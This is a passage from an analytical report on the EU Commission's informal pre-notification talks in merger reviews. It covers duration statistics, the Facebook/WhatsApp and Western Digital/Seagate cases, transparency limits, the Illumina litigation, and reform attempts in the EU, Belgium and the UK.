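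Nine of the 11 mergers ended in Phase I with remedies. On average they took 11.9 months from announcement to decision, including ten months in pre-notification. Ten months is about 304 days, so a case of average length would have fallen outside Cook's 300-day limit. Applying his method to 2025 would therefore exclude some of the longest talks that year.

The other two mergers went to Phase II, and the Commission cleared both without conditions. They took an average of 15.5 months, 8.4 before filing and 7.1 after. The informal stage was therefore longer than the formal one, whereas in Cook's averages for Phase II cases it had always been shorter. The companies that settled in Phase I also spent longer in talks than those that went on to Phase II, though two cases are too few for a firm comparison.

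| Average months from announcement to decision | Phase I with remedies | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| 2024 | 11.2 | 22.5 (5 cases) |
| 2025 | 11.9 (9 cases) | 15.5 (2 cases) |
| First half of 2026 | 7.8 (2 cases) | 14.1 (1 case) |

Dechert's Phase II average of 11.7 months for 2011 to 2016 is close to Cook's 337 days (about 11 months), even though the two used different exclusions and grouped the cases by different dates. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026) also gives averages of about 14.5 months for 2017 to 2020 and 19.35 months for 2021 to 2024.

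A single case can change a yearly average by several months. Korean Air's purchase of Asiana took 39.5 months, and without it the 2024 average for Phase II falls from 22.5 months to 18.2. Dechert reports both averages. But it left the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri's bid for the French shipyard Chantiers de l'Atlantique, which the companies abandoned after 49.7 months, out of its 2021 figures because it considered the unusual politics around the bid to make it an outlier. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023* (2023) gives an average of 12.5 months for Phase I remedy cases in the first nine months of 2023, based on two mergers. One took 15.1 months, so the other must have taken about ten.

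The long-term rise in the length of Phase I remedy cases is more reliable than any single year's figure, because nearly all of the added time must have come before filing. The formal period is normally at most 35 working days, or about 1.6 months. Subtracting that from the 7.3-month average for 2011 to 2016 leaves at least 5.7 months before filing, compared with ten months in 2025.

The exception is when companies withdraw a filing and submit it again, which gives officials a second Phase I. In cases from 2017 to 2023 where this happened, it added an average of 126 working days, only 33 of them formal review. The other 93 working days, more than four months, had no review deadline, and a count that stops at the first filing leaves them out. Companies rarely refiled before 2023, doing so in 9% of Phase I remedy cases from 2017 to 2022. Both remedy cases from the first nine months of 2023 involved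 a second filing, but Dechert found only one second filing in 2025.

The most recent figures suggest talks may have become shorter. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports that two Phase I remedy cases took about 7.8 months from announcement to decision, close to the average for 2011 to 2016. In one, the investment firm Carlyle bought the chemical company BASF's coatings business; in the other, the cement maker Holcim bought the building-materials company Xella. Dechert says the companies filed roughly five months after signing, although subtracting the formal period from 7.8 months leaves about six months.

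Both deals had a problem that was easy to fix. Carlyle agreed to sell a sealants business, and Holcim agreed to sell a concrete-block plant in Romania. Dechert warns against treating these deals as the new norm and still advises companies to allow 11 to 12 months for a Phase I clearance with remedies.

Linklaters counts the time before filing separately in *Rhino*, its online collection of EU merger data. For Phase I remedy cases, that time averaged 4.3 months in 2012 and more than seven months in 2021. The firm removed cases more than two standard deviations from the average, so these figures exclude unusually long and short talks.

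One of Linklaters' comparisons appears to be wrong. It describes the average time before filing in 2017 to 2019, 4.9 months, as almost 29% above 2012, but that is only 14% more than the 2012 figure of 4.3 months. A 29% increase would require a base of 3.8 months, perhaps the average for several early years, since the firm uses 2012 to 2014 as its base for Phase II. If the time before filing rose by 14% up to 2019 and then by more than 40% by 2021, most of the increase came during the pandemic.

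Linklaters left open whether talks would get shorter again afterwards. Dechert's averages of 11.2 months for 2024 and 11.9 for 2025 suggest they had not by the end of 2025.

A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane*, another law firm's review of 2025, found that conditional Phase I clearances took an average of 66 working days, down from 69 in 2024. That average covers many jurisdictions and is nearly twice the EU's limit of 35 working days. The small decrease is therefore weak evidence of a different trend in Brussels reviews, and no evidence about the talks before them.

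### What counts of the formal period leave out

Other researchers have measured only the time from filing to decision. The Commission publishes both dates, so these measurements are precise and can include almost every merger. By this measure, Phase I appears to have hardly slowed down.

Muhamedrahimov and Tuffin (2021), in *Analysing EC Merger Decisions*, assembled data on 7,823 cases from 1990 to 2020 for the consultancy Compass Lexecon. They found that the average Phase I review had fallen from about five weeks to four and a half because more cases went through the simplified procedure. Normal cases still took about five weeks. They considered the process increasingly efficient, but noted that officials can deal with the companies before the formal review period starts and that the five-week figure "obscures the full picture".

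They also found that Phase I decisions in normal cases grew from around 10 pages in the early 2000s to around 35 in the years before 2020. In Cook's data, the time before filing in these cases doubled over roughly the same period.

Formal reviews of simplified cases became faster, but companies may not have noticed. Cornerstone Research found that the average decision took 23 business days in 2010 and 19 in the years from 2014 to 2019, a reduction of almost six calendar days. But in Cook's figures, the average time before filing rose by seven days, from 58 in 2010 to 65 in 2016, so the whole process took about as long as before.

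It is uncertain how long companies now wait in simplified cases. Elliott and colleagues say the talks take a week or two, far less than Cook's 65 days. The Commission's 2023 reforms may have shortened the talks, but the two figures also cover different periods. Elliott and colleagues describe only the contact with officials, while Cook counted from the announcement, including the time companies spent preparing their first draft. A company that drafts for seven weeks and then talks to officials for two would fit both descriptions. The later figures from Dechert and Linklaters do not cover simplified cases.

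Leaving out the informal stage can also affect conclusions about whether a reform worked. *The Duration of the EC Merger Control Process* (Heim, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger, 2015) compares cases before and after the 2004 Merger Regulation, using 2,953 Phase I and 92 Phase II investigations. The average Phase I review lengthened slightly, from 23.0 to 24.3 working days, while the share of cases that went on to an in-depth Phase II investigation fell from 4% to 2%. Because of that fall, the paper concludes that the longer reviews did not mean the Commission had become less efficient.

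They wanted to include the length of pre-notification talks but could not get the data. Since they saw no sign that the role of the talks had changed after 2004, they did not expect the omission to bias their main findings. Cook's figures, published two years later, support this assumption for Phase II cases but not for Phase I. The average time before filing in Phase II cases was 102 days for 2001 to 2005 and 104 for 2006 to 2010. In Phase I, the overall average rose from 53 days in 2005 to 71 in 2010.

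These 18 extra calendar days are far more than the 1.2 working days that Heim and colleagues found in the formal period. If some companies avoided Phase II by talking to officials for longer before they filed, the fall in in-depth investigations came partly from lengthening the informal stage. A study of the formal period alone would count that fall as a gain in efficiency and leave out the extra time before filing.

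## Deals in which the informal stage mattered most

The informal stage affected two deals in ways that average durations do not capture. In 2014 the Commission questioned Facebook's rivals about its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp several weeks before Facebook filed. In 2011 the disk drive maker Western Digital filed one day after a competitor and had to sell a factory to get its merger cleared.

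### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook announced on 19 February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in cash and stock, according to Fortune (2016). It filed with the Commission 191 days later, and the Commission cleared the deal without conditions on the last of the 25 working days allowed for Phase I. About 85% of the time from announcement to clearance had passed before Phase I began.

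| Date in 2014 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Facebook announces the deal | 0 |
| By 28 May | Facebook asks the Commission to take the case | 98 |
| By 9 July | Officials have sent questionnaires to rivals | 140 |
| 29 August | Facebook files | 191 |
| 8 September | Rivals' answers to a second questionnaire are due | 201 |
| 3 October | The Commission clears the deal | 226 |

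For much of this time Facebook could not have filed in Brussels, because WhatsApp did too little business in the EU for the deal to go to the Commission automatically. The trade publication Mobile World Live reported that Facebook asked the Commission in May to review the deal for all 28 member states, which would avoid separate reviews in several countries. Thomas Graf, a Brussels antitrust lawyer quoted in Fortune (2014), pointed out that each national authority would have made its own requests for information.

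The Commission passed Facebook's request to the national authorities, which had 15 working days to object, so Facebook probably could not file before June, more than 100 days after the announcement. Facebook may already have been talking to officials, but settling who would review the deal took up some of the 191 days before filing.

By early July, officials had recently sent detailed questionnaires to several technology and messaging companies asking how the merger would affect competition, according to GigaLaw's *EU Questions Facebook's Competitors About WhatsApp Deal* (2014), a summary of a press report. Such early contact is exceptional under DG Competition's guidance.

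Around the time of the filing, the Commission sent a second, more detailed questionnaire, reportedly with answers due by 8 September, six working days after Facebook filed. In one question, which appears in the International Business Times' *Facebook WhatsApp Deal*, it asked what would happen to WhatsApp and its users if the app began collecting more data about them, such as their location, age and messages. Officials would have struggled to write such questions within days if they had first looked at the market on 29 August. They presumably learned what to ask from the July answers. But the second round also shows that they had not finished investigating when the formal review began.

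The formal review seems to have been uneventful. A week before the deadline, Smith (2014), in *E.U. set to approve Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp*, relayed a report that officials appeared unconcerned about the deal, despite objections from European telecoms companies. Officials had not yet held a "state of play" meeting, at which they normally tell the merging companies how a case is going. Either the informal work had settled their doubts, or they had never had serious ones. Cook leans towards the first, since he counts this among the complex mergers in which long talks may have replaced a Phase II investigation.

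The public announcement does not help to decide between the two. The European Commission's *Mergers* (2014), its press release on the clearance, describes an investigation of messaging apps, social networks and online advertising. The Commission found that WhatsApp and Facebook's messaging app were not close competitors, partly because many people used both. It also found that new apps were easy to launch and that advertisers would still have enough alternatives to Facebook. Some other companies had argued that WhatsApp was already a social network competing with Facebook, but the press release doesn't show whether they did so before or after the filing. It gives the filing date but mentions neither the July questionnaires nor any earlier contact with Facebook, so a reader would assume that officials had examined all three areas in five weeks.

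Even with the additional time, officials missed the important fact that Facebook could already match WhatsApp users to Facebook accounts. In its 2014 decision, the Commission wrote that Facebook "would be unable to automatically and reliably" match users' phone numbers to their accounts, according to *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. After Facebook began linking the two services in August 2016, the Commission concluded that the matching had been possible when Facebook filed, and that Facebook staff had known this.

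According to the European Commission hearing officer's report, Facebook acknowledged that it had given incorrect or misleading information and had been negligent. When the Commission announced the resulting €110 million fine, it noted that this was the first of its kind under the 2004 Merger Regulation. Rivals could tell officials a good deal about the messaging market, but they had little way of knowing what Facebook's engineers could do. Officials depended on Facebook for that information, and longer talks would not necessarily have changed this.

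The clearance remained in force. The Commission had considered in 2014 what would happen if Facebook integrated the two services, and concluded that Facebook would gain few new members because so many WhatsApp users already belonged to it.

### The hard disk mergers of 2011

At the start of 2011, the main suppliers of hard disk drives were Western Digital, Seagate, Samsung, Toshiba and HGST, a Hitachi subsidiary later renamed Viviti. Western Digital agreed to buy HGST, and Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's disk drive business. The European Commission's decision on the first deal, *Western Digital Irland/Viviti Technologies* (2011), gives an unusually full account of what happened before the two filings.

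| Step in 2011 | Western Digital and HGST | Seagate and Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| First contact with the Commission | 10 March | 14 March |
| Public announcement | 7 March | 19 April |
| Filing | 20 April | 19 April |
| Start of Phase II | 30 May | 30 May |
| Statement of objections | 18 August | None |
| Clearance | 23 November, with conditions | 19 October, without conditions |

Western Digital was the first to announce its deal and the first to approach the Commission. It then spent 41 days in informal talks, while Seagate spent 36 and filed a day earlier. Neither period was long for a case that went to Phase II. Seagate kept its deal secret until the day it filed, so measuring the informal stage from announcement to filing would give zero days for Seagate and 44 for Western Digital.

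The order of filing mattered because the Commission's priority rule favours the merger notified first. The Commission assessed Seagate's purchase as a reduction from five suppliers to four. It assessed Western Digital's purchase as if Seagate's had already gone through, and so as a reduction from four suppliers to three.

Some parts of the market had even fewer suppliers. Toshiba did not sell 3.5-inch drives for desktop computers or consumer electronics. Once the Commission treated Seagate and Samsung as one company, only three suppliers of these drives remained, and Western Digital wanted to buy one of the other two.

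To get clearance, Western Digital had to sell production assets for 3.5-inch drives, including a plant, according to ITPro's *EC clears Western Digital Hitachi deal*. It could not complete its own purchase until it had signed a binding sale agreement with a buyer that the Commission approved. Seagate did not have to sell anything.

IT World Canada's *EC okays Western Digital hard drive acquisition* says Western Digital would probably have avoided concessions by filing a day earlier. This is plausible, since the Commission cleared the merger filed first unconditionally. But HGST and Samsung were different businesses, and the Commission might have objected more strongly to losing HGST as an independent competitor, even in a market with five suppliers.

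In May 2011, Western Digital argued that the Commission should consider its merger and Seagate's together or, failing that, its own first. After the Commission opened Phase II, Western Digital dropped that request and argued that officials should review its merger as if Seagate's did not exist. It had been the first to sign and announce its deal, and the first to start talks.

The Commission replied that only the filing date gave companies enough legal certainty. The Merger Regulation has no explicit priority rule, but it requires the Commission to examine a notification "as soon as it is received" and counts every deadline from the filing. In the Commission's view, the first company to notify a harmless merger is entitled to have it cleared in time. If officials considered both deals together, they might block both, although one would have been acceptable by itself. They might also have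 to choose which one to block, and the law contains no criteria for that choice.

The Commission also rejected using the date of first contact to set priority, because informal talks are confidential and voluntary. If early contact secured a place in the queue, companies would approach officials long before they had the information needed for a filing, just to get ahead of competitors. The Commission's solution prevents this, but a company gets no priority for time spent in informal talks, however cooperative it has been.

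Cook mentions another possible rule, which would give priority to the first deal announced publicly. That would have put Western Digital first. The Commission considered announcement dates difficult to apply objectively, but it explained this less fully than its objection to signing dates, which was that outsiders may not know them. Companies could also abuse an announcement rule by announcing a deal before it was ready, to secure priority.

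Confidentiality made Western Digital's position worse. From 14 March the Commission knew about both deals, while Western Digital knew only about its own. The company complained that officials had let it believe they would assess its merger in a market with five suppliers, and that they could have warned it without revealing secrets. The Commission answered that Seagate's plans were highly sensitive for the stock market, that it had protected both sides' secrets equally, and that companies should have known the priority rule from its earlier published decisions. Any useful warning would probably have suggested to Western Digital that another merger was coming, so officials could hardly have helped it without harming Seagate.

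The company also complained that officials had asked, during the talks, for more information than Form CO strictly required. If that is right, the extra questions may have lost Western Digital its place, since it missed out by a single day. However, it would have needed some of the 41 days to prepare its filing, and a hurried filing could also have lost its place if the Commission had declared it incomplete.

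Once Western Digital was second, it had to defend its merger on the assumption that Seagate's would go ahead, without access to the file in Seagate's case. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* records that Western Digital asked for access in August 2011. The hearing officer refused because Western Digital was only a competitor in the Seagate case. He found that the objections to Western Digital's merger relied on just a few documents from that case. The Commission had obtained those documents again for Western Digital's file, and the company could see non-confidential versions.

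### How common such cases are

Cook lists four other complex mergers that the Commission cleared in Phase I after waits as long as Facebook's: GSK/Novartis (220 days), Chiquita/Fyffes (216), Holcim/Lafarge (204) and Airbus/Safran (201). He does not know why the companies waited. The Commission decided all five cases, including Facebook's, between October 2014 and January 2015. In 2014 alone, Cook found 23 Phase I cases in which companies filed 150 to 300 days after the announcement, and his list accounts for at most four of them. Some of the remaining companies may also have used the talks to avoid Phase II, while others may have been waiting for something else, as Facebook was when it needed the Commission to take its case.

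Waits this long have since become normal in difficult cases. The longest on Cook's list was just over seven months, well below Dechert's ten-month average for Phase I remedy cases in 2025.

Disputes over priority are much rarer. The Commission wrote in 2011 that it had dealt with filings so close together in very few cases. Cook names three pairs of mergers that the Commission had reviewed under the priority rule by then, in package holidays, satellite navigation and hard disks. The rule may still lead some other companies to cut their talks short for fear of a competing deal that never appears.

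Nobody outside the Commission can easily count the cases in which officials question rivals before a filing. The July 2014 questionnaires became public because people familiar with them spoke to the press. Case histories like these can show how informal work affects a review, but not how often it does.

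## What outsiders and courts can see of the informal stage

The Commission does not announce a merger review until the companies file. It publishes little about the earlier talks, even after deciding the case. The courts have also said little about them. The most relevant judgment, from 2022, concerned a different kind of delay before a filing, and the Court of Justice set it aside in 2024.

### The public record

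Article 4(3) of the Merger Regulation requires the European Commission to publish the fact that companies have notified a merger, along with their names, the nature of the deal and the sectors involved. In its 2021 summary of its procedures, the Commission said companies cannot have the fact of a notification treated as confidential. It has no similar duty to announce earlier talks, so a merger can spend ten months in pre-notification without appearing in the public record.

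Outsiders can follow a case quite closely after the filing. The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework*, a later summary, describes a website with the procedural steps, deadlines and public decisions in each case. The Commission wrote only that the length of the informal talks "varies in practice".

The European Commission rarely publishes the date of first contact. The 2011 decision on Western Digital is an exception, because the order of events was in dispute. The decision gives the date even for Seagate, which was not a party to that case.

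The Commission's final decisions don't have to describe the informal talks. Article 20 requires the Commission to publish the decisions that end a Phase II investigation, with the companies' names and the main content. It doesn't list Phase I decisions, although the Commission publishes those too. Most of the difficult mergers in Dechert's count for 2025 ended in Phase I, so publication in most difficult cases depends on the Commission's practice rather than on Article 20. The simplified procedure used for easy cases normally ends in a short-form decision, which gives outsiders less to read.

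Even these decisions can take months to appear, because the companies first propose which business secrets to remove. The Commission approved the energy company E.ON's purchase of much of its competitor Innogy on 17 September 2019. The public version had still not been published on 2 December, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2077/2019/FP on the European Commission’s failure to grant access*. The Ombudsman handles complaints about maladministration in EU institutions. Its public list of cases, *Search inquiries*, includes a March 2026 entry about the Commission's failure to reply to someone concerned about how long it takes to publish merger decisions.

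Companies' own announcements fill some of the gaps by giving the date of the deal and, often, the approvals it still needs. Listed companies also give investors a lot of information about their markets. But a company can announce a deal without saying when it first approached the Commission, and some companies announce nothing when they sign.

### Rivals, customers and other authorities

In exceptional cases, DG Competition contacts other firms before a merger is filed. The merging companies can object, but DG Competition does not need their consent. The companies can prevent such contact by keeping the deal secret, because officials may approach other firms only once the deal is public.

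A competitor that reads about a deal in the press can write to the Commission at any time. DG Competition notes that merger cases have no formal complaints procedure, but an informal complaint can still have a large effect. In December 2020, a complainant the Commission did not name objected to the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer screening tests. Officials held a video call with the complainant ten days later and later took up the deal, even though it was too small to require notification.

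Third parties gain a right to be heard in the formal procedure, which begins with the filing. The merging companies' customers, suppliers, competitors, managers and recognised workers' representatives can qualify. In Phase II, officials may give them an edited statement of objections, on condition that they keep it confidential. DG Competition urges anyone with concerns to raise them "as early as possible", but officials may already have discussed a merger with the companies for months when a customer first hears of it from the notice of its filing.

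Even the merging companies have no right to see the Commission's file before the statement of objections. DG Competition may show them important submissions against the deal earlier, but only once Phase II has begun. Companies that settle in Phase I therefore negotiate remedies without a right to read what their rivals have told officials.

National authorities in the EU receive a copy of each notification within three working days. The Commission can share information with them earlier, and must involve them if the companies ask to transfer the case. It needs the companies' consent to share their confidential information with authorities outside the EU, so officials often raise this during the talks. Without such contact, one authority may not know what another is doing. For example, the Commission told the General Court that it learned of the British authority's inquiry into Illumina and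 Grail only on 7 December 2020, 11 weeks after the companies announced the deal.

| Stage | What the public can see | What customers and competitors can do | What EU national authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks before the announcement | Nothing | Nothing, unless they hear of the deal | Nothing automatically |
| Talks after the announcement | The companies' own statements | Write to officials, or answer them in exceptional cases | Nothing automatically |
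| Phase I | Names, sectors and deadlines | Answer questionnaires and apply to be heard | The filing, within three working days |
| Phase II | The same, and notice of the investigation | Also comment on an edited statement of objections, if officials provide one | Further important documents |
| After the decision | An edited decision | Read the edited decision | The decision |

### Deals that leave no decision

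Companies sometimes redesign or abandon a deal during the talks. If they abandon it before filing, the Commission has no notification to publish and no decision to take. If they also never announced the deal, outsiders may never learn that it existed. When an announced deal collapses, outsiders have to rely on the companies for the reason. Officials may have warned that they would oppose it, or the buyer may have lost its financing.

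These missing cases can distort any count of how often the Commission intervenes. It received 384 filings in 2025 and, by Dechert's count, imposed conditions in nine cases and blocked none, an intervention rate of 2.3%. If officials had persuaded companies to drop ten other deals before filing, the true rate would be 19 out of 394, or 4.8%. If those ten deals had collapsed for financial reasons, the rate would still be 2.3%. The Commission's monthly statistics cover notifications and their outcomes, so they cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

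Redesigned deals create a similar bias. Suppose two manufacturers compete only in Spain, and officials object to that overlap during the talks. The seller keeps its Spanish business, the companies file the smaller deal, and the Commission clears it without conditions. If the companies had filed the original deal and promised to sell the Spanish business, the same objection would have counted as an intervention. The promise would also have been legally binding and public.

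The Commission therefore probably intervenes more often than its published decisions suggest, though nobody outside it can say how much more. It could publish the number of companies that ask for a case team each year, which outsiders could compare with later filings to get a rough upper limit on the number of deals dropped before filing. Outsiders would still need the companies to explain why they dropped those deals.

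Courts cannot examine a case in which a company drops its merger after an informal warning, even if the warning was wrong, because there is no decision to challenge. Companies can challenge a decision that blocks their merger, as Airtours did in a case decided in 2002.

### Complaints to the hearing officer and the Ombudsman

The hearing officer has little to do with the informal stage. DG Competition's guidance mentions access to the file, the time allowed for answering a statement of objections, and the objectivity of inquiries into remedies, which all normally arise after a filing. It also covers "other procedural issues", so a company could complain to the officer about the talks, though Cook found that few do. The guidance gives the officer no power to end the talks by declaring a draft complete.

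Outsiders can ask for documents under the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, but they are unlikely to get them. In July 2019 a lawyer for two German energy companies asked for all unpublished documents from the notification and pre-notification of the E.ON deal, or else for versions without business secrets. The Commission refused in August, and again in October after the lawyer asked it to reconsider.

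The Commission relied on a "general presumption", accepted by the EU courts, that disclosing documents from a merger file would harm the companies' commercial interests and the Commission's investigations. The presumption continues after the decision, and the Commission argued that it could last 30 years or longer. The Commission added that it might have to reopen the case if E.ON broke its commitments, and that disclosure would then disrupt the Commission's decision-making.

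The lawyer argued that the merger would affect millions of consumers and what they paid for gas and electricity. The Commission answered that protecting the investigation is more important when a merger affects more customers. The lawyer also needed the documents to prepare a court challenge. The Commission replied that it would publish an edited decision, and that the time limit for a challenge would start only then.

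The European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The office accepted the argument about commercial interests and did not examine the other arguments. It also saw no overriding public interest in disclosure, since the Commission was going to publish its decision. Publication would help someone who wants to know why the Commission approved the deal, but the decision need not describe what happened in the talks. The case does not settle whether the talks were fair or lasted too long, because the Ombudsman was not asked.

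Access to documents may since have become harder. In *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the campaign group Privacy International objects that the Commission has written presumptions of secrecy into its internal rules and guidance, particularly for competition cases. The group warns that officials can now refuse requests with little explanation.

### What the courts have said about delay

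The EU's courts have repeatedly explained why merger reviews have deadlines. In *Portugal v Commission* (2004), the Court of Justice found that limiting the length of a review serves legal certainty and the companies' interests. In *Cementbouw* (2007), it described the deadlines as suiting both good administration and business. These reasons apply equally to a company waiting to file, but the deadlines do not protect it.

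Companies waiting to file can rely on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a more general right to have EU institutions handle their affairs "within a reasonable time". The General Court applied this right to a step before notification in its July 2022 judgment in *Illumina v Commission* (CURIA, 2022).

The Commission received the complaint about Illumina on 7 December 2020. On 19 February 2021 it invited national authorities to refer the deal to it, and France did so in March. The law set no deadline for this invitation, which the Commission sent 47 working days after receiving the complaint.

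The General Court found this unreasonable. Most of the information officials used was already public when the complaint arrived. Officials had also waited until January and February to ask four national authorities whether those authorities could review the deal. The Commission could show that it had worked on the case throughout, but the judges did not think that was enough. In Phase I, officials have 25 working days for a fairly full examination of a merger, so the judges expected a preliminary look to take no longer.

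Illumina still lost, because the General Court would annul a decision for delay only if the delay had also harmed the company's ability to defend itself. Illumina had been able to comment before the Commission accepted the referral, and it could not identify any serious error that an earlier hearing would have prevented. If a delay is unreasonable but does not harm the company's defence, the company has to sue for damages instead. The court also held that Illumina could not challenge the invitation letter separately, because the letter was only a preparatory step towards a later decision.

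In September 2024 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside for a different reason. Its press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), explains that the Commission may not accept a referral from a national authority that has no power to examine the deal under its own law. The Court annulled the Commission's decisions on that ground and, according to the full judgment, *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024), saw no need to consider the other grounds of appeal.

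The Court of Justice did not rule on the General Court's finding that 47 working days was too long. FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C‑611/22 P and C‑625/22 P / Opinion* (2024), a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, lists the duty to act within a reasonable time among the subjects of the appeal. Lawyers can still cite the General Court's reasoning, but its judgment no longer stands. The general right to a reasonable time does not depend on that judgment.

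The Court of Justice confirmed that Illumina could not challenge the letter informing it of France's request, because the letter did not settle the Commission's position. A challenge to a case team's comments on a draft filing, or to its request for more data, would probably meet the same objection.

A company could try to apply the 25-day comparison to ordinary talks, which averaged ten months, or more than 200 working days, in Phase I remedy cases in 2025. But in *Illumina* the Commission caused all of the delay, and the companies did not learn of the invitation until March 2021. In ordinary talks the companies spend some of the time writing drafts, agree to continue, and may legally file whenever they like, so a court would have to decide how much of the ten months was the Commission's fault. Companies that eventually obtain clearance also have little reason to spend years litigating that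 question.

Competitors would have even more difficulty ending informal talks, because they would be asking for a decision on a merger that nobody had yet filed. WilmerHale's *Judicial review of mergers* describes the case of Schlüsselverlag J.S. Moser, an Austrian publisher that complained to the Commission in May 2001 about a merger the Austrian authorities had approved in January. Moser sued the Commission for failing to take a decision, and lost both at first instance and on appeal in 2003.

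Litigation influences the Commission indirectly. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial review of mergers in the EU* notes that few companies appeal, but argues that the possibility of an appeal has made the Commission's analysis better and less arbitrary. That possibility also helps explain why talks in difficult cases have grown longer.

### How much secrecy the talks need

The case for confidentiality is strongest before a deal is public. News of a planned takeover can move share prices, unsettle employees and attract rival bidders. If companies could not rely on secrecy, many would approach the Commission only after announcing the deal, and officials would lose the chance to raise problems while it was still easy to change.

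Companies would also describe their markets less candidly if competitors could read the drafts. Secrecy also protects customers and competitors, who may fear retaliation if a powerful supplier learns that they opposed its merger.

Informal talks mostly disadvantage people who are not part of them. Customers and competitors may have only a few weeks to respond to a case that officials have been discussing for most of a year. In a cartel case, *Bank Austria Creditanstalt*, the General Court recognised a public interest in knowing "as fully as possible" the reasons for the Commission's actions. Merging companies have a better claim to privacy than the fined bank in that case, because proposing a merger is not an offence. But the public has much the same interest in how the Commission uses its powers.

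Most arguments for secrecy concern what the companies tell officials, and they are much weaker for dates. After deciding a case, the Commission could publish when the companies first made contact, when they sent each draft, and whether officials questioned other firms before the filing. This would not reveal board papers or profit margins. In 2011 the Commission disclosed how long Seagate had planned a deal in private, so there is a precedent for publishing such dates, though some companies might object to revealing how long they had planned theirs.

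## Attempts to shorten or time the informal stage

The European Commission has tried to shorten pre-notification mainly by asking companies for less information, through reforms in 2013 and 2023. In 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) instead set a target of 40 working days for the talks. UK talks have become shorter since then, but the CMA also had fewer difficult mergers to review, and companies may now do more of the work before the CMA starts counting the days.

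### The EU's 2013 package

In its 2013 package, which took effect on 1 January 2014, the Commission raised the market-share limits for the simplified procedure from 15% to 20% for mergers between competitors and from 25% to 30% for mergers between suppliers and customers. According to Citron (2013), in *EU merger control*, the Commission expected that up to 60 to 70% of mergers could qualify, about 10% more than before. For normal cases, it reduced the number of markets that companies had to describe in detail and identified information they could ask to leave out.

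Vestager said in March 2015 that the talks had become shorter. Connolly (2015), a lawyer at Sidley Austin, replied in *EU merger simplification* that companies might still not be getting clearance any sooner. Connolly pointed out that the Commission had also added to the filing forms. It wanted more internal documents, even in some simplified cases, and information on every plausible market definition. Some "short" forms ran to 50 or even 100 pages. Companies might therefore be spending longer on their first draft, before the talks began.

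Connolly also noticed that officials approved some simplified cases eight or nine working days before the deadline, and concluded that they had nothing left to review by then. The early approvals could also reflect how little review a harmless merger needs at any stage. Cook's count, which includes drafting time, only partly supports Vestager.

The Commission's own evaluation, published in 2021, was more favourable. According to Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues, it found that companies had 46% fewer questions to answer and saved at least 25 working days per simplified case, and that the Commission saved roughly 5,500 working days overall. But according to their brief, simplified cases were also more than five weeks shorter than normal ones, including the talks. Five weeks is 25 working days, so the companies' time saving seems to come from comparing the two procedures, not the years before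 and after the reform. Some of that difference would exist under any rules, because simplified mergers are easier to begin with.

A real saving of 25 days for some mergers would be hard to detect in the averages. If a tenth of all mergers moved to the simplified procedure and each saved 25 days, the average for all mergers would fall by 2.5 days, but Cook's averages changed by more than ten days from one year to the next.

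### The 2023 package

Vestager later promised to review how to cut back the talks, according to *Crucial changes expected in EU merger control*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The resulting package took effect in September 2023. The Commission advised companies with the simplest deals to file without talks, and expected the simplified procedure to cover about another 10% of cases, bringing the total to at least 80%.

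It also expected less work in normal cases, estimating that about 14% of the overlaps between competitors that it used to examine under the normal procedure, and up to 19% of the supply relationships, would no longer need an extensive market investigation. It dropped Form CO's questions about trade associations, cooperative agreements and trade between member states. As in 2013, it also added some, including tables on products that the companies and their competitors are still developing.

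The simplified procedure has since grown more than the Commission forecast, to just over 90% of Phase I approvals in 2025 by Elliott and colleagues' count. That figure does not measure how long companies waited to file the shorter form. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on the length of the talks since September 2023, or on how many companies skip them.

The Commission also hoped to free officials for complex cases, but by the end of 2025 Dechert's averages did not show shorter talks in those cases.

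### Agreed timetables and the Belgian figures

In its 2021 paper, the European Round Table for Industry proposed that officials and companies in straightforward cases begin the talks by agreeing on a non-binding timetable and the questions to cover. It wanted simplified cases to skip the talks. It also asked the Commission to stop pressing companies not to file in July, August and December. Officials often justify this pressure by saying that customers and competitors answer slowly during holidays, so some companies delay filing for reasons unrelated to their merger.

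The association acknowledged that many case teams already agreed timetables, but its members still complained of long talks in easy cases, so the practice had not solved the problem. Nobody seems to have compared cases with and without a timetable. Companies could cite an agreed date when complaining to senior officials, but the case team would still decide when the draft is complete.

Belgium's experience suggests that easy cases can involve long talks at national authorities as well as at the European Commission. The Belgian Competition Authority first published its average durations in 2025, and A&O Shearman's *Belgian merger control reviews impact M&A timelines* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

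| Belgian procedure, 2024 | Informal talks (working days) | Formal review (working days) | Share of time before filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 45 | 8 | 85% |
| Standard | 74 | 43 | 63% |

More than 80% of Belgian filings go through the simplified procedure. Talks under that procedure took 45 working days, or 63 calendar days. That is close to Cook's average of 65 for simplified EU cases in 2016, although the two counts may start at different points. Belgian officials needed only eight working days after the filing, so they had evidently done most of the work before it.

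The authority has doubled its staff since 2021 and in 2022 set up a merger team with 20 case handlers. It says the changes made its work more efficient. Its workload also grew, from an average of 27 decisions a year between 2013 and 2021 to 43 in 2024. Without average durations for those earlier years, outsiders cannot tell whether the extra staff shortened the talks. The authority has promised a comprehensive review of its merger procedure.

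### The UK's 40-day target

Companies do not have to notify mergers in the UK and may complete them without clearance. The CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026) shows that the CMA considered 881 mergers in 2025 and investigated only 39 in Phase 1. Companies still file difficult deals, because the CMA can investigate on its own initiative, forbid the buyer to integrate the business and order the buyer to sell it. This threat has been enough to make companies sit through long talks, even without a formal ban like the EU's on completing a merger before clearance.

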